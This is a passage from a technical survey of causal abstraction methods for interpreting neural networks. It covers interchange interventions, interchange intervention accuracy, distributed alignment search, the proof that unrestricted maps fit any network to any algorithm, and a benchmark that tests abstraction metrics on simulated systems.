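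This algorithm gives the right answer for every input, but its last step fails an intervention test. Suppose we run the network on 3 and 5 and overwrite the first two neurons with 4 and 0, their values for 6 and 2. The bit is now 1, so the algorithm returns 3, but the network returns half of 4 + 0 + 8, which is 6. The results differ because the network uses the size of the difference between a and b, which the bit doesn't record.

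### Swapping a stored sum

An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's activations on one input with those it had on another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose we suspect that a group of neurons in a middle layer stores x + y. We run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 7), and record the activations of those neurons. We then run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), overwrite the same neurons with the recorded values, and let the later layers finish the calculation.

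If the neurons store x + y, the swap replaces 3 with 9 and leaves z at 3, so the output should be 12. Other hypotheses about the same neurons give other predictions:

| What the neurons store | Output after the swap |
| --- | --- |
| nothing that later layers use | 6 |
| x alone, or y alone | 9 |
| z alone | 10 |
| x + y | 12 |
| y + z, or x + z | 13 |
| x + y + z | 16 |

An output of 13 would count against x + y but would not show whether the neurons store y + z or x + z. The choice of inputs also matters, because different hypotheses can predict the same output. The 2021 paper uses (4, 5, 6) as its source, for which x + y and y + z both predict 12. These two hypotheses make the same prediction whenever x and z change by the same amount from base to source.

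Because a single swap can agree by luck, researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (pairs on which network and algorithm give the same output after the swap) / (all pairs tested).

If x, y and z each range from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of them. Suppose the neurons actually store y + z. The hypothesis that they store x + y would still predict the right output for 6.7% of the pairs. If we tested only pairs like (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), it would score 100%. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the pairs.

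A network can also give correct answers and still have an imperfect IIA. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that computes a logical function correctly on all four possible inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each allows 16 ordered pairs of base and source, so there are 32 swaps. The network and the algorithm give different outputs on six, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

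IIA is an average, so it can hide rare failures, just as a small average leak can. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) proposes a stricter measure, the largest error over all interventions. In practice, nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so even a worst-case score covers only the swaps researchers think of.

### Rotating before swapping

The method so far assumes that each macro-variable has its own neurons. In trained networks, a neuron usually contributes to several concepts, and each concept is spread over many neurons. Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds b − a. They hold 3 and 1 on a base input with a = 1 and b = 2, and 10 and 2 on a source input with a = 4 and b = 6. Copying only the first neuron's value into the base run gives 10 and 1, which corresponds to a = 4.5 and b = 5.5, so the swap changes both variables and sets neither to its source value.

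To swap a alone, we have to convert the two activations into a and b, replace a, and convert back, which gives activations of 6 and −2. Apart from a constant factor, this conversion is a rotation by 45 degrees.

In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns one. The researcher specifies an algorithm, a layer and the number k of dimensions that a variable may occupy. The swap then changes the base activations h_b to

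h_b + RᵀR(h_s − h_b),

where h_s are the source activations and the k rows of R are directions of unit length at right angles to each other. Only the part of the activations that lies along those directions changes. An optimiser adjusts R, leaving the network's own weights alone, until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses the name "what-then-where" for this approach, in which researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network.

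When variables share neurons, we need some guarantee that they are separate. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues require that setting two different variables has the same result in either order, and that setting one variable twice leaves only the second setting. The digits of a number meet both conditions. If we change the tens digit of 273 to 4 and the units digit to 9, we get 249 whichever we change first. Reversing a switch fails the second condition, because reversing it twice restores the original position.

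Distributed alignment search optimises the same score that researchers report, so a high IIA is convincing only on pairs that the optimiser did not use. A rotation also cannot separate variables that the network stores in a curved or nested arrangement. Geiger and colleagues cite "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks as an example. Finally, although each half of a swapped state comes from a real input, the combination may never arise from one, so the network's response may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

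In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried the addition example on GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model. They trained it further until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. At the output of each layer, they searched for 256 directions that behaved like one of the three numbers, one of the three partial sums, or the total.

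Up to layer 4, the researchers could locate x, y and z separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. In between, they could locate single numbers and partial sums with only partial accuracy. Of the partial sums, they located x + y most accurately, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and, when it processes y, can use information about x but not about z. The algorithm a person would guess first, adding x and y and then z, was therefore the best of the three, but it did not accurately describe any layer.

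The total had an IIA of 100% at every layer, even where the network had not started adding. If we swap everything that affects the answer, the output is always the source's answer, whatever algorithm the network uses. The result shows that 256 dimensions are enough to carry the relevant information, but it does not identify an algorithm. Vague hypotheses score higher on IIA because they make fewer predictions that could fail.

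Pîslar and colleagues respond by combining algorithms. A combined model might use x + y for some inputs, another partial sum for others, and no intermediate variable for the rest. They measure the combination's accuracy and how many inputs it explains with some internal structure. Explaining more inputs usually lowers accuracy, but the combinations explained more inputs than single algorithms at every level of accuracy. Reporting a partial fit this way is more honest than giving a single average. However, a model that can switch algorithms between inputs is also easier to fit, so it needs testing on new inputs.

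### Circuits and patching

Activation patching, a standard technique in mechanistic interpretability, overwrites some of a model's activations to observe the effect. When the new values come from a run on a different input, it is called an interchange intervention. Researchers often patch activations without stating an algorithm, but in *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues show that one common use still tests a small causal model, with one variable each for the input, the patched component and the output. If swapping the component's activations always changes the output as much as swapping the whole input does, all of the input's influence passes through that component.

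Circuit analysis fits the same scheme. Researchers claim that a small set of connections is sufficient for some behaviour, and they test this by disabling all the others and checking whether the behaviour remains. The higher-level model has an input, an output and a switch for whether the other connections are disabled, and in this model the switch has no effect on the output. This is a faithfulness test because it changes parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, whereas the swaps in the addition example change parts that it includes.

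A good explanation should pass both tests, and causal scrubbing combines them to some extent. It replaces the activations passed along the circuit's connections with activations from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and those passed along other connections with activations from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay about the same. As Geiger and colleagues note, causal scrubbing doesn't intervene on the higher-level model, so it doesn't check whether changing a variable has the effect that model predicts.

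Features and circuits are higher-level descriptions, so mechanistic interpretability already relies on tests of this kind, and researchers can test coarser descriptions the same way. For example, they could test a claim about a persona if they stated which activations represent the persona, what determines it, and how changing it should alter the model's replies.

These claims share a scheme but are not equally informative. Disabling a component can show that a model uses a concept, but not what it does with the concept. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested for a more detailed structure, an algorithm that judges whether one sentence follows from another by comparing matching phrases and combining the results in the order given by the grammar. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of a difficult test set right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the algorithm. An LSTM,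 an older type of network, got 46% right and showed no such structure. This is only weak evidence that the structure helps with the task, because the two networks differ in many other ways.

### Causal abstraction and closure

An exact abstraction often implies closure. Suppose two network states have the same macro-values but lead to different macro-values later. No algorithm that uses only those macro-values can predict both outcomes, so the square will not commute. However, a macro-process can be closed, meaning self-contained, even if nobody has stated its rules, whereas causal abstraction compares a stated model with the network by intervening on both.

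A description can be closed on ordinary inputs but still fail as an abstraction. Suppose a network that adds three numbers keeps a spare copy of x + y that no later layer uses. On ordinary inputs, the copy and z together predict the output perfectly, so no further detail about the network improves the prediction. But overwriting the copy doesn't change the output, so the copy can't correspond to S in the algorithm.

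Geiger and colleagues make the same point about probes, which are small programs trained to read a concept from a network's activations. They construct a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. No amount of observational data alone can rule this out.

An abstraction can also be exact even when the macro-process is not closed. Suppose the network does compute x + y as an intermediate step, so every swap gives the predicted output. After each problem, a separate program sets the next one, drawing the new x from the small numbers if the old y was even and from the large numbers if it was odd. The algorithm is still an exact abstraction of each addition. But the sequence of stored sums is not closed, because knowing whether y was odd or even helps predict the next sum, and the current sum seldom reveals this.

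A variable for a model's persona could control each reply exactly as a researcher predicts, even if the persona's later development depends on details of the conversation that the variable leaves out. Swapping the variable's value within single replies would not reveal this dependence. Interventions are needed to test whether a persona produces the replies, but the claim that it persists on its own needs a test of closure over the conversation, which checks whether the variable's current value predicts its later values without the omitted details.

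### What it takes to carry out an algorithm

Researchers can use the same theory to define what it means for a network or a brain to implement an algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. A translation, such as a rotation, redescribes the system with different variables without losing information. Researchers have to state which kinds of translation they allow.

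Their main example is a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects, each either matching or different, and has to say whether the two pairs are alike in this respect. The answer is "yes" for two matching diamonds and two matching faces, or for two pairs that both differ. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that played the roles of these two intermediate results in a neural network trained on the task, but they found both results after rotating the activations of a hidden layer.

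Geiger, Harding and Icard contrast this with a circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The circuit also records whether the first pair matches but never uses that record. The record and the answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so a translation can recover every variable in the algorithm. To set the first comparison to "different", however, an experimenter has to replace the rule that computes the answer, a far more drastic change than overwriting a stored value. By their definition, the circuit implements the algorithm if such translations are allowed. They accept this result but understand why many people would not want to explain the circuit's success by saying that it follows the algorithm.

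The account also adopts three conditions for part of a network to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. The algorithm's variable for the second pair meets all three conditions. It tracks whether the objects match, the answer depends on it, and setting it to "different" when the objects match produces a wrong answer. Activations that play the same causal role in a network as this variable can therefore represent the same thing.

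The third condition causes trouble when an algorithm fits a network only approximately. Suppose the network treats one pair of different objects as if they were the same. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents them, but an algorithm with a special exception for that pair fits the network better, and under that algorithm the network made no mistake. To call it an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it is less accurate. Dennett's observers make the same kind of choice when they treat a failed prediction as noise. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may be preferable if it predicts better in general, or if some larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and corrects it.

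On one account, causal explanations should answer questions about how things could have gone differently and make some control possible. Identifying the algorithm a network implements does both, because it lets us predict which intervention on the network will produce which result. But the control is only as natural as the interventions it requires, and those depend on which translations we allow between the network's states and the algorithm's. If any translation is allowed, almost any large enough network that solves a task implements every algorithm that solves it.

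## Why unrestricted matching fits any network to any algorithm

An alignment map specifies which activations of a network stand for which variable of an algorithm. Researchers usually allow only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any reversible map, they can, under fairly mild assumptions, match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then 100%, no matter how the network solves the task.

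The map works on one layer at a time. It converts the layer's activations into an equal number of new values, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. Swaps then work as they do after a rotation. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
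- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

### A lookup table for four inputs

A toy network shows how the theorem works. The network receives two bits and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Its hidden layer has two neurons. The later layers use only the first neuron, and output 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. The second neuron has a different value for each input.

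| Input | Serial number | Activations | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 1 | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| 01 | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | (1, 3) | 1 |
| 11 | 4 | (−1, 4) | 0 |

The network has already computed the answer by this layer. Suppose someone claims instead that the layer stores the first bit in a variable S, which the network later compares with the second bit. If we take S from a run on the source input 10 and put it into a run on the base input 01, S becomes 1 and the second bit is still 1, so this algorithm predicts an output of 0.

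We can make the network match the algorithm by choosing a map that converts each input's activations into the input's serial number written twice, so that 00 becomes (1, 1), 01 becomes (2, 2) and so on. The first number stands for S, since the serial number identifies the input and therefore its first bit. Swapping S from 10 into 01 gives (3, 2). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it converts back into. To get an output of 0, we choose activations with a negative first neuron, such as (−1, 3.2). The 3.2 only keeps these activations different from all the others, so that the map stays reversible.

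Of the 16 pairs of base and source, four pair an input with itself and change nothing. For each of the other 12, we work out the algorithm's answer and choose activations that produce it. The IIA is now 100%, although the network never uses S, because the map is a lookup table that we filled with the answers.

Simpler maps cannot do this. Swapping either neuron alone gives the predicted output for 8 of the 16 pairs. If S can occupy any one direction in the layer, as in distributed alignment search, the best direction raises this to 11.

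### The general proof

The proof extends the same construction to larger networks:

1. Recode each layer so that every single new value identifies the whole state of the layer, as the serial numbers did. There are enough real numbers to do this for any list of inputs.
2. After a swap, the new values still reveal what each of the algorithm's variables should be, and therefore what the algorithm would output.
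3. Convert the swapped values back into some unused activations that lead to that output. At least one suitable setting exists by assumption, and because small changes to it leave the output the same, there are always more settings than swaps.
4. Repeat this at each layer. The spare neuron carries information about the earlier variables forward, including any changes to them.

Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable for language models. One can list all texts, and all images of a given size. Some networks lose information about their inputs, for example by setting negative numbers to zero. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights keeps all inputs distinct with probability 1, as long as it computes with exact real numbers. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. A language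 model may have tokens that can never be the most probable, but this seems rare in practice.

Rounding is a more serious problem for the first step of the proof. A 16-bit activation has 65,536 possible values, so the value of one neuron can't distinguish more inputs than that. On real hardware, each variable would need many neurons. The theorem also proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it or that it would work on inputs its maker hadn't considered.

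### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. They first used the task described in the previous section, comparing two pairs of objects, and a network with three layers of 16 neurons that solved it with over 99% accuracy. On this network, they compared rotations with a non-linear map, which was a reversible neural network.

With rotations, the algorithm that compares each pair separately matched the early layers much better than the third layer. A researcher could conclude that the network makes the two comparisons early and then discards the results. With the non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect at every layer, so that conclusion depended on the choice of map. The most flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

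The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed at around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues found that the non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but never got above 55% on 1.28 million. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but the one they trained seems to have been too small to represent it.

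The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on the middle layer of four Pythia models, which are open language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task.

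With non-linear maps, the IIA was 100% for all four models when their weights were still random. The algorithm also matched the two smallest models after training, although less accurately, and these models still could not do the task. A model can match the algorithm and still fail the task because, without a swap, converting the activations and converting them back changes nothing, so the model's ordinary answers stay as bad as before. The right answers appear only after a swap, which means that the map supplies the computation missing from the model.

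Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on swaps that they had not used for training, so these maps must have learned some general rule rather than just memorizing the training swaps. But the IIA was low when the test sentences contained none of the names in the training sentences.

Training did reduce how flexible the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm nearly perfectly throughout, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and rotations came close only once the model was fully trained. This suggests that training gradually built the variable into the model in a simple form, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation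 may partly learn the task.

### The dilemma

Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any variable that a network stores nonlinearly, but those who allow arbitrary maps will find every variable they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity in a map to accept for a higher IIA.

How much the linear restriction misses depends on how often networks use non-linear representations, which is disputed. Sutter and colleagues cite a finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard count the same finding as linear, because the circle lies in a plane and a rotation can isolate that plane. They say that nobody has yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have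 them. This gives the linear restriction only limited support, because most of the searches they cite assumed linear representations from the start.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into a "parasite" that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps make this more likely. In one test, such a map made it appear that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding a parasite doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, since the network could still store it non-linearly.

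An earlier dispute was about much the same problem. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that swapping activations along some direction can change a model's output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still lets researchers predict and control the model. Both points can be true, because researchers can control a model through a dormant pathway even if that pathway explains the model's ordinary behaviour poorly.

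### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the map does not guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on the same task as the toy network above. They then tried every map that gives each variable its own neurons, with no rotation.

They first looked for circuits that could do the task with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose inputs and output fit the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. When they started from algorithms instead, they tested two. Both achieved an IIA of 100%, and they matched the network in 159 ways in total.

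All 159 matches use one of only two algorithms, so most of them must differ only in where they place the algorithm in the network. That is less worrying than a disagreement about what the network computes, because a network may well contain spare copies of a variable. But the two algorithms are also conflicting accounts of what the network computes, and IIA cannot be used to tell which is right.

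The task has only four basic inputs, and richer behaviour can rule out some explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, with no clear change beyond four. Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models are much larger than any of these networks and also do far more, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

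### Rocks that run programs

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised this kind of problem. They argued that on a naive account of computation, almost any physical system runs almost any program. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different states. We can pair its first state with a program's first state, its second with the program's second, and so on. On the naive account, the rock has then run the program.

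David Chalmers replied that computation requires more than such a pairing. The system must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state, and these parts must affect each other as the program requires, even in circumstances that never arise. The rock fails this requirement because it would have gone through the same states if the program had received a different input.

Causal abstraction makes a similar demand, and Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the theorem is a stronger triviality argument than the older ones. The toy network responds to every swap as the algorithm predicts, which the rock could not do. The choice of parts seems wrong, because the map defines S by a code that has nothing to do with how the later layers work. But if we required parts to be neurons, we would also have to reject the network from the previous section, in which researchers found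 both comparisons only after a rotation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the network does, in a minimal sense, implement all these algorithms. They point out that even such a match gives perfect control, and they suggest reading the proof as instructions for constructing the interventions. But they say that a claim of this kind can be true without explaining much.

The argument from control is weaker than it seems, because we had to work out the algorithm's answer to each swap before we could fill in the toy lookup table. Anyone who can overwrite activations can already make the network produce any output they like, and the map only labels each change.

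Their account of explanation is more convincing. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, not just how it handles a fixed list of inputs. Suppose a child succeeds at the two-pair task with shapes and faces. If she does so by comparing each pair first, she should also succeed with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. This prediction works only if she represents "same direction" in the way she already represents "same expression". Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that an algorithm supports such predictions when its variables correspond to representations the system itself uses. They cite a study by Jing Huang and colleagues, who located variables in language models using only linear maps. These variables helped predict whether a model would succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

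### Possible remedies

The obvious remedy is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think that the relevant features are linear. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds a limit on size, so that its linear maps can't magnify a faint signal into a strong one. The formal theory gives no reason to prefer either restriction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an abstraction of a network carries over to any reversible redescription of it, however tangled. The case for a restriction therefore has to come from evidence about how networks store information.

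Researchers could instead allow any map but penalise complexity. A lookup table for n inputs needs n² − n entries for swaps, which is 12 for four inputs and 999,000 for a thousand. If the network really contains the variable, one short rule covers all the swaps. But researchers have not agreed on how to weigh complexity against accuracy. Those who used probes had the same argument and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it. Reporting the IIA for a range of maps, from simple to complex, is more informative than reporting it for one map chosen in advance. For the largest Pythia model, for example, an eight-layer map alone would have shown no change during training.

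Testing the map on unseen inputs is probably the most useful check, because people want an explanation to hold for new cases. The inputs have to be of a different kind from those used to fit the map. Randomly chosen test swaps did not reveal that the match to untrained language models was spurious, but new names did. Even then, a flexible enough map might pass the test by learning a rule that covers every name, and a real variable might fail it because the variable exists only for a narrow range of inputs.

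A comparison with an untrained network measures how much the map can do by itself. If a map scores 100% on random weights, a score of 100% on the trained model is no evidence about what training produced. This control is easy to run and researchers should use it routinely, but subtracting one score from the other would be a mistake, because the smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which made the information harder for the map to extract. A related control, which researchers first used for probes, gives the map an arbitrary variable to find and checks whether it succeeds.

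*Parasite Features* recommends using flexible maps only when simple ones fail, and then checking whether the resulting pathway is parasitic. This seems better than banning flexible maps, but it shifts much of the work from finding a match to examining it.

The last option is to accept several descriptions. Méloux and colleagues point out that Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who wants only to predict or steer a model may not care which of several successful explanations is true. For those who do, Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an alternative. They suggest adding a test of faithfulness, which covers the parts that an explanation leaves out. This could rule out some of the 45,543 interpretations,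 because explanations that place the computation in different neurons should predict different results when someone disturbs those neurons. If two explanations predict the same results for every such experiment, there may be no basis for choosing between them.

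## Experiments on systems whose correct higher level is known

A measure of how well an explanation fits can give a good score to a wrong explanation or a bad score to a right one. Researchers can't tell how often this happens by studying language models, because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. They can find out by trying the measure on systems that people already understand, much as Jonas and Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor.

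Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They paired each system with its accepted higher-level account, then made broken versions by changing the account, the system or the map between them. A good measure should give the correct versions a low error and the broken ones a high error.

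### Ten systems with an answer key

| Fine-grained system | Higher-level account | One of the broken versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 particles that attract and repel each other | a gas law relating pressure, volume and temperature | the gas is too dense for the law |
| individual predators and prey | equations for the sizes of the two populations | prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast in the equations |
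| 1,000 particles diffusing along a line | the heat equation in one dimension | the equation has a diffusion rate of zero |
| a 16 × 16 lattice of vibrating atoms | the heat equation in two dimensions | the diffusion rate is ten times too high |
| a magnet whose atoms could also move | the Ising model, a standard model of magnets on a rigid grid | the coupling between neighbours is twice its true strength |
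| a transformer compiled from a program | the program, which ranks the numbers in a list | the ranks are in reverse order |
| a network of genes in six cells of a fly embryo | a signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | the account names the wrong cells |
| the wires of a two-bit adder | arithmetic on whole numbers | "or" replaces "exclusive or" |
| the voltages in a small adding circuit | logic gates | random noise disturbs the voltages |
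| the transistors of the MOS 6502 | logic gates, or the processor's instructions | one bit of the accumulator is stuck at 0 |

The transformer is the only neural network in the set. Its weights come from Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into a transformer, so the algorithm it runs is known.

Observational measures compare the outputs of the system and the account on ordinary inputs. Functional measures compare how those outputs change when an input changes. Information-theoretic measures assess what the system's internal states contain, for example by training a probe to read a variable from them. Causal measures compare the system and the account after an intervention. Méloux and colleagues put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and required scores of at most 0.10 on a correct account and at least 0.15 on a broken one.

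Many measures were excluded early, some because they apply only to systems that change over time and others because they produced no score for most of the systems. Information bottleneck scores, which reward compressing the input while keeping what is relevant to the output, gave high errors even to correct accounts because they are sensitive to details of the data unrelated to the mechanism. Several functional measures had the same problem. Other measures rarely rejected correct accounts but failed to detect many broken ones. The causal abstraction measures separated correct from broken accounts best and applied to the most systems.

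### The causal abstraction error

The best performer was a new measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE). In an exact abstraction, the two routes to the algorithm's state agree after every intervention. The CAE is the average amount by which they differ:

CAE = average over interventions i of D( τ(Run(Lᵢ)), Run(H_ω(i)) ).

As in the notation for exact abstraction, L is the system and H is the higher-level account. D measures the distance between the two results, and the average also runs over any randomness in the system. If D is zero only for identical results, a CAE of zero means the account is right for practically every intervention the tester might draw.

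In the three-number adder from earlier, a tester might set the partial sum S to 9. She then has to put the network into a state that stands for 9, picking one at random if there are several. If their effects differ, the CAE goes up, so the measure tests Woodward's stronger requirement that all ways of making the same change have the same effect. She can also pick a state of the neurons first and then work out which value of S it stands for. Both methods give zero for the same accounts, but their scores for an imperfect account can differ because they sample different states.

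Like the CAE, IIA averages over interventions, but it compares only outputs and sets variables only to values they had on some other input. The CAE can also compare intermediate variables and set several variables at once, each to any value the account allows.

The CAE also includes a faithfulness test. Méloux and colleagues collect the parts of the system that the higher-level account leaves out into a dummy variable, Φ. In some trials, they intervene as usual and then overwrite the parts in Φ with noise. They leave the higher-level account unchanged, because according to it these parts don't matter. If the noise changes the result, the parts do matter, and the error rises.

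### Six wrong accounts that give the right outputs

A measure can do well on the ten systems by catching only gross errors, such as a reversed ranking. Méloux and colleagues therefore constructed six small cases in which a wrong account agrees with the system on every ordinary input. For each case, they scored the correct and the wrong account 100 times and tested whether the two sets of scores differed significantly.

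| Case | System | Wrong account | IIA | CAE without faithfulness test | Full CAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Hidden influence | an ignored resource multiplies the final number of prey | only the starting populations matter | missed | missed | caught |
| 2. Hidden backup | y = m or (a xor b) | y = m | missed | missed | caught |
| 3. Wrong intermediate | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | missed | caught | caught |
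| 4. False mediator | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | caught | caught | caught |
| 5. Unreachable value | m is always 0 or 2, and y is on if m ≥ 2 | y is on if m ≥ 1 | caught | caught | caught |
| 6. Missing link | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | missed | caught | caught |

None of the observational, functional or information-theoretic measures consistently distinguished the accounts. In case 4, for example, y equals 3x + 2 in both the system and the wrong account, so no amount of ordinary data can distinguish them. But setting m to 0 leaves y at 3x + 2 in the system and changes it to 0.5 in the account.

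Case 2 shows why the faithfulness test matters. "Xor" means that exactly one of a and b is on. On ordinary inputs both are off, so the backup path does nothing and y equals m. A common test of whether components are irrelevant is to switch them all off, but here that would change nothing, so the account would pass. Setting a and b independently at random makes them differ half the time. Whenever they differ while m is off, y switches on, although it should stay off according to the account.

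Case 3 is less clearly an error. If x is 5, then m is 10 in the system and 15 in the account, but both give 13 for z. IIA does not detect the difference because a swap gives the system and the account their own stored values of m, so the outputs still match. A researcher who measured m in different units could call the "wrong" account correct. The CAE detects the difference only because Méloux and colleagues fixed the units in advance. Fixing them is reasonable for a population of rabbits, but a network's activations have no natural units.

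Two results for IIA are hard to explain from its definition. In case 6, swapping m between two inputs changes y in the system but not in the account, so IIA should catch the error. In case 5, the two accounts disagree only when m is 1, and copying m from another input can never produce a 1, so IIA should miss the error. Both results probably depend on how the researchers implemented the swaps. The failures in cases 1 and 2 are more informative, because ordinary swaps never directly change the parts that an explanation leaves out.

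In case 5, the faithfulness test makes the correct account harder to distinguish from the wrong one. The extra noise sometimes pushes the system into the region around m = 1, which it never reaches by itself, and this raises the correct account's error too. The full CAE still separates the two, but it needs more interventions than the version without the faithfulness test. A similar problem is likely in language models, where overwriting everything outside a circuit with noise creates activations that no text would produce. Causal scrubbing avoids some of this by using activations from other real inputs.

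### A gas law outside its range

The CAE is a numerical score rather than a pass-or-fail result, which makes it useful for descriptions that hold only in some conditions. Méloux and colleagues show this by comparing their simulated gas with the ideal gas law, which treats particles as points that do not interact, and with the van der Waals equation, which corrects for the particles' size and attraction.

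In a thin, warm gas, both laws had errors between about 0.01 and 0.05. As the researchers increased the density, the error of the ideal gas law rose steadily, while that of the van der Waals equation stayed below 0.05 up to a higher density. Above a density of 0.45, in the simulation's units, both had an error of about 1. Both also failed at low temperatures, where the particles clump together. When the researchers raised the temperature in the ideal gas law to different powers, the error was lowest at the correct power, 1, and rose on either side.

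The CAE was less good at ranking two laws that both work. Méloux and colleagues write that in the thin gas the van der Waals equation was slightly more accurate in most conditions, but in their results it had the lower error only when volume and temperature determine the pressure (0.014 against 0.023). The ideal gas law had the lower error when pressure and temperature determine the volume, and when pressure and volume determine the temperature. Each figure comes from ten samples, so the differences may be due to chance.

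Researchers often want to stack descriptions, for example by explaining a network with a circuit and the circuit with an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues prove that the total error is then at most the sum of the errors at each step. If the circuit describes the network with an error of 0.03 and the algorithm describes the circuit with an error of 0.04, the algorithm describes the network with an error of at most 0.07. The proof requires a particular distance D and interventions that match across the levels, so that testing the algorithm on the circuit covers the same changes as testing it on the network. When those conditions hold, researchers can bound the error of the coarsest description without comparing it directly with the weights.

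### What the answer key doesn't cover

The benchmark is easier than the task that interpretability researchers face. For the gas, the predators and prey, the magnet and the 6502, the map from the fine to the coarse level leaves the variables unchanged. The gas simulator already outputs pressure, volume and temperature, and all three simulators of the 6502 output the contents of the same registers. The tests on these systems therefore compare the outputs of two simulators. They don't show whether the CAE could distinguish good maps from bad ones when mapping transistors to registers, which is the kind of structure that Jonas and Kording's methods failed to find. The compiled transformer has a similar limitation, because the variables in its account are the numbers in the list and their ranks, which are the network's inputs and outputs.

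Most of the systems also have no parts in Φ, so the faithfulness test has nothing to disturb in them. The gene network does have parts in Φ. Two of the paper's appendices contradict each other on whether the two-bit adder does. The evidence for the faithfulness test therefore comes mainly from cases 1 and 2, which the test's inventors designed.

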